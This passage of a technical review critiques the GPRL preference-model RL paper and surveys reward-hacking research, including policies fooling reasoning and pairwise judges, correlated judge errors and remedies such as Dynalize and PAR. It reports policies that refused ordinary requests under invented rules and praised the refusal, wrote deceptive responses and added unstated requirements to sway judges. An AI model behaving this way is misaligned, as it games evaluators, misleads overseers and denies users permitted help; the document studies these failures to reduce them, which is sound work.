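Increasing the number of dimensions (k) from one to three produced the largest gain. Most of that gain came from adding the second dimension, which brought the score to 51.86. Beyond three dimensions, the score fell slightly, to 56.18 with k = 4 and 55.74 with k = 6. Umer and colleagues suggest that Skywork-Reward contains only a few separate qualities to learn, so further dimensions pick up noise, but these declines are too small to support any explanation.

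Separate normalisation seems to matter less than the number of dimensions. Umer and colleagues tested this by normalising all three dimensions with one shared mean and standard deviation. The shared mean is zero, and dividing every dimension by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged. With equal weights, the advantage is then the response's total GPM score, rescaled, much as if GRPO had used that total as its reward.

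This simpler version scored 52.34, which is 8.13 points above k = 1. Normalising each dimension separately added another 4.17 points. About two thirds of the gain from having three dimensions therefore didn't require normalising them separately, although the controller was on and may have changed their weights.

Separate normalisation also mainly affected length. It cut the average answer from 2,104 characters to 1,600, while the raw win rate barely changed, from 47.86 to 48.33. Similarly, with the smaller GPM, answers shrank from 2,168 characters to 1,699 and the raw win rate rose from 44.86 to 45.21.

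It is unclear why three dimensions helped so much. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter GPM of Zhang and colleagues scored 91.86 with three dimensions and 91.37 with one. Half a point of accuracy seems too small to explain a policy that is 8 to 12 points better. The GPM with more dimensions may be more accurate on the kinds of responses policies write during training, which RewardBench doesn't measure. Adding up three dimensions also produces larger advantages, which make the KL penalty relatively weaker, and this could have contributed too. Training with k = 1 and a smaller KL coefficient would be an easy way to test this explanation.

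Umer and colleagues also varied the group size. The score rose from 47.83 with two responses per group to 53.62 with four and 56.51 with eight, but only to 56.74 with 16. They attribute the poor results of small groups to noisy variance estimates. In a group of two, normalisation also discards the margin in each dimension and keeps only the winner, so combining the three dimensions amounts to a vote. Even so, GPRL with groups of two scored higher than GRPO with groups of eight.

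### Why were GPRL's answers so short?

Umer and colleagues give the lengths in tokens, but the unit is almost certainly characters, because an average of 1,600 tokens would be more than three times the 512-token limit during training.

That limit may itself have kept the answers short. English text has roughly four to five characters per token, so the policy could write about 2,000 to 2,500 characters before training cut it off. An unfinished response will usually lose to a finished one, so training with such a limit encourages any policy to stay below it, regardless of how the preference model scores long answers.

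The limit can't explain why GPRL wrote less than GRPO, because it applied to both. But it weakens the comparison with GPO, whose answers reached 3,249 characters with an 8-billion-parameter GPM. Umer and colleagues attribute GPRL's shorter answers to separate normalisation, but with shared normalisation its answers were still 2,104 characters long, so most of the difference from GPO must have another cause. With k = 1, where there is nothing to normalise separately, the answers averaged 1,738 characters.

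The GRPO baseline's answers didn't get longer either. They averaged 1,893 characters, slightly fewer than the starting model's. Umer and colleagues interpret the baseline's low scores as a sign that the policy collapsed onto whichever quality the scalar reward was most sensitive to. They don't identify that quality, though it evidently wasn't length.

Some of the length-controlled figures also look odd. Length control usually lowers the score of a policy whose answers are longer than the baseline's, which average 2,049 characters. It did so for every such policy that GPT-4 Turbo judged in the results of Zhang and colleagues and in *SimPO*. GPRL with shared normalisation wrote longer answers than the baseline at both GPM sizes, yet length control raised its scores by 4.48 and 2.27 points. This is possible because the correction uses the difference in length on each instruction rather than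 the overall average, but it is unusual enough that someone should recompute the figures from the original responses.

### How strong were the other baselines?

Umer and colleagues don't seem to have rerun SPPO or GPO, although they present all the methods as starting from the same model. All eight of their AlpacaEval results for these two methods match the third-round results of Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places, and the average lengths match too. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure exactly. The win rates for DPO and the SimPO method also match those in *SimPO*.

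Copying published results is common and saves a lot of computing, but small differences between laboratories then affect the comparison. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct before further training has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 in *SimPO* and 23.07 in the results of Zhang and colleagues, while Umer and colleagues quote about 22.6.

They also chose the third round of SPPO and GPO, saying it gives those methods' best scores. But GPO's length-controlled win rates with the 8-billion-parameter models peaked in the second round, at 41.79 with Bradley-Terry and 40.81 with the GPM. Using these scores would hardly change GPRL's lead.

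A more serious omission is a better version of SimPO. The 44.70 in the table comes from training on pairs that PairRM had labelled. *SimPO* also reports results with labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and the same starting policy. *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of SimPO, includes its own runs of these baselines:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
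|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with ArmoRM labels, *SimPO* | 48.2 | 47.5 | 2,000 |
| DPO with ArmoRM labels, *AlphaPO* | 47.19 | 45.61 | 1,974 |
| SimPO with ArmoRM labels, *SimPO* | 53.7 | 47.5 | 1,777 |
| SimPO with ArmoRM labels, *AlphaPO* | 51.66 | 46.54 | 1,806 |
| GPRL with the 8-billion GPM | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |

GPRL's lead shrinks from 11.81 points to between 2.8 and 4.9 against this version of SimPO, and its raw lead is less than two points. ArmoRM scores several named qualities but combines them into one number, so a scalar signal came close to GPRL without any reinforcement learning. GPRL's 14.59-point lead over GRPO may therefore be due as much to that particular baseline as to scalar rewards in general. Umer and colleagues knew of the ArmoRM results, because they cite one for a different starting model.

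The SimPO policy that scored high on AlpacaEval got worse at other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With half the learning rate, SimPO kept nearly all of the policy's mathematical ability but scored only 44.6 on AlpacaEval. Umer and colleagues don't report either test for GPRL, so we can't tell whether its accuracy fell similarly.

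### Results on other benchmarks

Umer and colleagues also tested the policies on MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard v2. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users. Its WB-Score grades each answer on a scale up to 100, and its WB-Reward compares answers with those of three other models, on a scale from −100 to 100. The table includes the policies trained with 8-billion-parameter preference models.

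| Method | MT-Bench | WB-Score | WB-Reward | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.90 | 35.90 | 8.16 | 0.9% |
| SimPO | 8.03 | 37.05 | 9.57 | 1.0% |
| SPPO with Bradley-Terry | 8.02 | 36.14 | 8.33 | 0.9% |
| SPPO with GPM | 8.12 | 35.21 | 7.18 | 0.9% |
| GPO with Bradley-Terry | 7.87 | 35.87 | 8.25 | 0.8% |
| GPO with GPM | 8.03 | 35.98 | 7.42 | 0.9% |
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 7.69 | 35.41 | 8.62 | 0.8% |
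| GPRL | 8.33 | 37.98 | 11.15 | 1.3% |

GPRL came first on all of these benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. On WB-Score it was 2.57 points ahead of GRPO and 0.93 ahead of SimPO. Without the controller it scored 37.06, level with SimPO.

The Arena-Hard results are too close to zero to be useful. With 500 questions, the gap between 0.8% and 1.3% amounts to two or three wins. The scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In *SimPO*, the same starting model won 22.3% of comparisons with an early version of GPT-4 on the original Arena-Hard, and the SimPO policy won 33.8%. Umer and colleagues say their reference answers came from that same version of GPT-4, and they attribute the low scores to the starting model's weakness on difficult questions. A much stronger reference model would explain the difference better.

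On MT-Bench, GPRL's lead over the next-best policy is smaller than the disagreement between papers' scores for the same methods. Zhang and colleagues report that GPO scored higher with the Bradley-Terry model (8.26) than with the GPM (7.54), but Umer and colleagues report the opposite order, with 7.87 and 8.03. Only one of the four SPPO and GPO scores is the same in both papers. Zhang and colleagues also report scores as high as 8.38, above GPRL's. *SimPO* warns that MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has so few questions.

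Surprisingly, GPRL scored a full point higher than the best SPPO or GPO policy in MT-Bench's coding category, and 2.84 points higher than GRPO on WildBench's mathematics and data tasks. Umer and colleagues consider these categories outside the training data, and suggest that the GPM gives enough information to reward better reasoning. They caution that this is a transfer effect and does not replace training with a program that checks answers.

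### Other starting models

GPRL also improved three other starting models, using the same 8-billion-parameter GPM:

| Starting model | Before training | After GPRL | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.7 | 58.27 | 50.04 | 1,612 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 74.31 | 67.42 | 1,791 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.4 | 63.79 | 60.18 | 2,186 |

The first two columns are length-controlled win rates. These runs show that GPRL works with more than one starting model, but none has a GRPO baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the GPM did better than a scalar reward.

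For Gemma, Umer and colleagues compare GPRL with the score of 72.4 reported in *SimPO*, which GPRL beats by 1.9 points. *AlphaPO* reports 73.72 for the SimPO method on the same model, which reduces GPRL's lead to 0.6. Either lead could easily be due to chance. Unlike GPRL, the SimPO version of Gemma has also been tested in Chatbot Arena, where people vote. It ranked 25th there in September 2024, while the original Gemma ranked 36th.

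Qwen's answers averaged about 3,100 characters before training and 2,186 afterwards. Umer and colleagues see this as further evidence that separate normalisation controls length. The 512-token limit is a simpler explanation, since an answer of 3,100 characters would usually exceed it.

### How certain are the results?

The paper gives one figure for each setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars. The 1.4-point standard deviation on AlpacaEval covers only the choice of instructions, not differences between training runs, which the results in *AlphaPO* suggest also matter. Its scores for DPO and SimPO differ from the original ones by 1.0 to 2.7 points starting from Llama 3, and by up to 4.8 points starting from Mistral 7B. GPRL's lead over GRPO and the decline without the controller are larger than any of these differences. The controller's benefit at the third epoch is borderline, and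 the differences between three, four and six dimensions are negligible.

The text also contains two small errors. Umer and colleagues write that the controller changed the first-epoch scores by up to 0.59 points, but the largest difference in their tables is 0.23. They also call the gain from two dimensions to three the largest single gain, but the gain from one to two was larger. Neither error affects the main findings, but the two figures for GRPO make it harder to tell which run each number describes.

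All the outside measures rely on model judges. Umer and colleagues didn't collect human ratings or track a gold reward model during training. They acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo is biased towards certain lengths and styles. If the GPM shares those biases, scores in the runs with the controller could have stayed stable even as the policy became more polished and less accurate.

Umer and colleagues list several limitations. GPRL can't recover a quality that the GPM fails to represent. They used only one preference dataset and one set of prompts, so three dimensions may not be the best number for other datasets or prompts. They also can't guarantee that the controller will stabilize.

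No independent replication seems to have appeared. The appendix refers readers to the abstract for the code's address, but the abstract doesn't contain one. A replication wouldn't need unusual resources, because the main training runs fit on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs. The most useful additional experiment would be to run GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward for the same five epochs, using several seeds and KL coefficients.

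## Can a policy learn to fool a judge that compares or reasons?

GPRL's benchmark scores come from model judges, so the scores could stay high while a policy exploits a weakness that the judge and the preference model share. Policies have learned to fool even judges that compare responses directly and reason in writing before they decide. Both are ways of improving a judge, and a more capable judge should have fewer weaknesses.

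### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies using judges with and without written reasoning. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton and used the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge.

1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9.
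2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then GRPO rewarded them for accurate scores.
3. Three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.
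4. The gold judge scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts as training went on.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score but didn't prevent the hacking. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

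With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares these outcomes with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
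| No reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 14 billion | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| Reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 8 billion | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| Reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 4 billion | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 8 billion | 89.3 | Kept rising |

How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed responses poorly predicted how well policies trained with it would score. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, but policies trained with the reasoning judge scored far higher.

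### What the gold judge rewarded

Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from the Llama 3.1 policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

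The trick also worked on Arena-Hard V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Policies trained against judges that learned to reason by GRPO alone fooled those judges but not the gold judge. The smaller judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning may therefore have inherited its weaknesses, so that responses that fooled them usually fooled the gold judge too. Liu and colleagues instead take the difference as evidence that detailed supervision makes a better judge. But GPT-4.1 was also fooled, although it had no part in training, so some of these weaknesses must be common to several models.

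### The same experiment with comparisons

Most of these experiments used judges that score one response at a time. Liu and colleagues also trained two pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters, one with reasoning and one without, and rewarded each of a Llama 3.1 policy's responses by its win rate against the others in its group. These win rates always average ½, so they can't show whether the policy is improving. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

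The results followed the same pattern. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, but its policy hacked it severely. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%, and its policy scored very high under the gold judge by writing deceptive responses. On Arena-Hard V2, this 8-billion-parameter policy nearly matched OpenAI's o3:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
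| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Policy trained on the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Policy trained on the single-response reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

The two trained policies don't provide a fair comparison of pairwise judging and scoring, because the pairwise judge had 8 billion parameters and the scoring judge had 4 billion. The pairwise run took about six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues didn't repeat it at a larger scale.

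One of the policy's tricks exploited the comparison by adding requirements that the user had never stated, which its own response met and the competing response didn't. GPT-4.1 often treated these requirements as real. A GPM processes each response separately, so text in one can't change how it processes the other. It otherwise resembles the non-reasoning pairwise judge, which also gave verdicts without written reasoning and didn't prevent hacking.

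### A stronger judge can still apply the wrong standard

Better judges help in some settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. One judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked that judge's assessments.

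They took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

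The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both judges accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the response never made, and accepted related ideas in place of the required one.

Even the policy trained on the stronger judge didn't clearly write better answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that frontier models judging without the criteria preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and even a judge that applies its criteria perfectly can't correct for what they leave out.

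### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which one a policy would exploit first. They calculated each flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per training step, p̂ is how often the starting policy produces the misleading pattern, and FPR (false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts that pattern as correct. Their product is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step.

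Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, meaning that about 3.1 responses per step are expected to fool the judge with it. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy will probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

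Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in 36 main runs, 12 of which ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified the first pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's frequency alone in 2. Predictions recorded in advance were right in 9 of 10 further runs. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can later replace it.

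Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If a judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, and 0.7 on easy ones, where they accepted about 64%. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick much more strongly when few other responses in its group are rewarded.

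A judge's size and accuracy did not protect it from being fooled. The smallest of the seven, with 0.5 billion parameters, was almost impossible to fool, while the largest, with 35 billion, accepted one nearly empty answer on 85% of problems. Policies exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the 93%-accurate model that judge was built from in only one of three.

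All seven judges checked mathematical answers against a known solution, and none compared two responses. The policy produced the patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have tested how often a pattern beats the policy's ordinary responses under a pairwise judge, which would be the natural equivalent of the false-positive rate.

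### Order, length and style

Pairwise judges are also prone to position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The direction of the bias also varies by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no overall position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second text in Claude Haiku 4.5.

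Average error rates understate how much these errors matter in GRPO. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked judges which of two texts students would find easier, and found position bias mostly on close pairs. Such pairs are common in a GRPO group. Judges whose verdicts depended more on the order of the texts also contradicted themselves more often across sets of three texts (correlation 0.93). Most of these contradictions weren't cycles, and they probably reflect the same indecision as the position bias.

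The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge always picks the first response, each response wins once and the pair becomes a tie. This doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 for a group of eight. Randomizing the order also prevents a systematic advantage and requires no extra calls, but it leaves more noise.

Neither method corrects a preference for length or style, because reordering the responses doesn't change their length or style. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also notes that other biases remain once position bias is gone. A GPM gives consistent verdicts in either order by construction, so it needs no correction for position bias, but it can still learn these other biases.

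Comparing responses may strengthen a judge's biases toward style. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argued this, and Tripathi and colleagues later found that an assertive, wordy or flattering style swayed pairwise verdicts more easily than single scores, even though the judges had instructions to consider only how well each response followed the request. When two responses were equally good, judges often gave them the same score but rarely called a tie when comparing them. If a judge has to find a difference, it may choose a superficial one.

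### Training with scores or comparisons from one judge

Matched training runs nevertheless tend to favour comparisons. In the MatrixReward experiments, win rates beat single scores by a wide margin, but the judge received different instructions in each case. Shen and colleagues also ran a more closely matched test, in which the judge applied the same criteria to either one response or two, and the same formula combined the results. Comparing responses raised the average over four benchmarks from 57.9 to 63.0. The gain was 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but less than 2 on WildBench and WritingBench. The judge used in training also graded all four benchmarks.

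Yang and colleagues checked their policies with a judge that hadn't provided the rewards. These are the results after one epoch, with the first two columns from Deep Research Bench:

| Reward | Training judge | New judge | HealthBench-Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1 | 14.1 | 47.3 |
| One score per response | 38.6 | 30.5 | 50.4 |
| Weighted average of scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 24.2 | 50.6 |
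| GDPO | 40.6 | 33.5 | 48.2 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 35.5 | 51.7 |

The policy trained on win rates came first in every column, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the training judge. But its lead over the policy trained on single scores shrank from 7.7 points to 5.1 with the new judge, and to 1.3 on medical questions. The policy trained on averaged criterion scores fell from second place to last among the trained policies, which suggests that much of what it had learned raised its scores only with the training judge. Both judges on Deep Research Bench are Qwen models, so they may still share weaknesses. Yang and colleagues also didn't use the new judge on the policies from the second epoch, by which time training on single scores had collapsed.

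*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when a reward model ranks the responses in a group instead of scoring them. But the baseline score is the probability of beating a reference response, so the experiment tests two ways of using comparisons. RRC also treats cycles as errors and removes them before computing rewards, whereas a GPM is designed to represent them.

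### When judges make the same mistakes

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because judges are often wrong on the same pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs, then when one is wrong, a given second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time.

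They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average error correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges counted as about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one, so using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Frontier judges' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

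These correlations were measured on ordinary responses, but training rewards a policy for finding responses that fool its judge, and those responses will also fool a second judge with the same weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 gave high scores to a policy that had stopped answering questions, and reading its responses revealed the problem. GPRL relies on model judges throughout, so having people read a sample of its fifth-epoch responses would be more informative than another model's score.

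## Can reward hacking be reduced while keeping a scalar reward?

At least two remedies have reduced reward hacking considerably while still giving each response a single number. One penalises bad behaviours as they appear, and the other flattens high rewards. Such remedies shouldn't help much if Umer and colleagues are right that the scalar form of the reward is the root cause of hacking.

### Penalties written during training

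Baldo and colleagues developed Dynalize for counselling and short stories. It keeps a Bradley-Terry reward model and subtracts penalties, which it updates during training.

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their rewards. It looks for habits that make responses worse but that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It writes at most one new penalty each time, and only if the habit appears in responses to at least two prompts.
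3. A smaller and faster model, the judge, reads every new response and decides which of the active penalties apply.
4. Dynalize removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

The reward for response y to prompt x at step t is then

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t}h_j(x,y)$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score, 𝓑_t is the set of active penalties, and h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 if it doesn't. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. A reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets 0.4, so it loses to a reply that scores 0.8 and triggers none. This is still a scalar reward, because it doesn't depend on the other responses in the group.

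A penalty has to be added before the behavior it targets appears in every response. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if every response in a group receives the same penalty, the penalty cancels out.

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The outside measures were MindEval, where a judge grades simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and a creative-writing benchmark scored up to 100.

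| Task and training reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The Dynalize policies earned less reward than the other policies but scored higher on the benchmarks, so the others' extra reward probably came from hacking. The Dynalize policies finished a little below their best scores, which may be chance or a slower version of the same decline.

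### What the penalties caught

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, much as the word "galactic" spread to almost every story. Under Dynalize, the share also rose until a penalty for it took effect. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scores. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum that supplied the story prompts grew from 1% to 59%.

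Beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when a model does it in most conversations. A reward model that reads one response at a time can't detect this pattern, and neither can a GPM, which compares responses to the same prompt. GLM 5.2 can, because it reads responses to 16 prompts together. For this kind of hacking, seeing many prompts at once matters more than whether the reward is a scalar.

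GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmarks, so the policy might have learned to write what GLM 5.2 scores highly. Baldo and colleagues checked this by having two other models grade the same counselling conversations. The final gap between the policies was 0.52 under one and 0.70 under the other, compared with 0.43 under GLM 5.2. No people graded the conversations. The largest gain was also on MindEval's criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, and the instructions for writing penalties mention formulaic openers and templated structure.

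A policy can also replace a penalised habit with a similar one. One of the four sample replies from the Dynalize policy opens with "Got it." The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Does a better reward model solve the problem?

Dynalize's penalties also show which mistakes the reward model makes, so Baldo and colleagues tried to correct them. They paired high-scoring counselling replies that triggered no penalties with penalized replies to the same prompts. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model.

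A new policy also hacked the retrained reward model, mostly in different ways. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had risen only from 78.48% to 78.61% with retraining, so it gave little indication of how easily a policy could exploit either version.

This somewhat supports the view that scalar reward models are inherently easy to hack. But Baldo and colleagues didn't retrain a GPM in the same way, so the result could equally mean that any model trained on a limited set of preferences has more flaws than one round of corrections can remove. *One Bias After Another* likewise found that five high-quality reward models were still biased on length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on these problems. Its correction reduced the targeted biases without making the rewards less accurate overall.

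Training on longer conversations didn't prevent hacking either. Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model would have the earlier replies as context and might penalise repetition. The MindEval score still peaked and then declined with the reward model alone, but it stayed high with Dynalize.

### Stopping early and staying close

Early stopping would have achieved much of what Dynalize did. At their best checkpoints, Baldo and colleagues' ordinary runs scored 3.69 and 58.9, which closes almost three quarters of the final gap with Dynalize on both tasks. But stopping there prevents further learning, and Dynalize's best scores were higher on both tasks, so there was more to learn.

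A stronger KL penalty has a similar drawback because it penalizes any change in the policy, even an improvement. Suppose a counselling policy is learning to ask one clear question instead of three, and to begin with "Okay". A larger KL coefficient slows both changes, while a penalty for "Okay" slows only the second. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that a KL penalty can greatly reduce hacking but limits how far the policy can improve. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* adds that the penalty can preserve biases of the original model that users don't want.

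### Flattening high rewards

A third approach leaves the reward model alone and changes how much its high scores are worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed Preference as Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The formula gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats y_ref, a response from the starting model. Raising a response's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the PAR reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, which are the least reliable. Fu and colleagues found that these probabilities matched an outside judge's preferences fairly well up to about 0.8 but became less accurate above that.

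They first tested PAR with PPO on a model with 2 billion parameters. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reward | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| From an average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
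| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unchanged reward, the policy eventually produced near-gibberish. Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the average reward. In a second epoch, the win rates for WARM and the rescaled reward fell, while PAR's stayed high.

### Does it work with GRPO?

A later version of the paper tests PAR with GRPO and finds a smaller, less consistent benefit. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while its reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 62%. PAR made little difference with the two Gemma models, and with Qwen3 4B its final win rate was 81%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 84%.

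Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to a more stable value model in PPO, but GRPO has no value model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably reduces the benefit further, because it undoes much of PAR's flattening of high rewards. Suppose three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. PAR turns these leads into nearly equal rewards of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. GRPO then rescales them to advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 without PAR.

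Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise a policy's best score. Its main benefit is that the score stays near its best for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Two of the researchers also judged 200 responses from PAR policies and preferred them to the starting model's about 70% of the time, but they didn't judge policies trained without PAR.

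### Comparisons that can't overrule a check

When a program can check part of the task, developers can limit a learned judge to decisions that the check leaves open. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, do this for agents that fix software bugs. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, first runs the project's tests on each attempt. The policy itself then compares pairs of attempts at the same bug that had the same test result, with a correct fix available for reference. A Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into a score q between −1 and 1, and the reward becomes

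$$R=\begin{cases}1+a_1q & \text{if the tests pass}\\ a_0q & \text{if they fail}\end{cases}$$

As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every passing attempt gets a higher reward than every failing one, however highly the judge scores the failing one. In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so the comparisons changed only the rewards of failed attempts. After 400 steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. In a shorter run, random rewards of the same size gave no improvement, so the comparisons must have carried useful information. The experiments didn't test whether the policy learned to fool its own judge.

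G3PO, the method of Pronesti and colleagues that ranks responses by correctness before using a learned score, does have such a test. They trained policies on mathematics for three times the usual number of steps, using G3PO or GRPO on the sum of the two rewards:

| Method and training length | Accuracy | Learned score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO, three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
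| G3PO, usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO, three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

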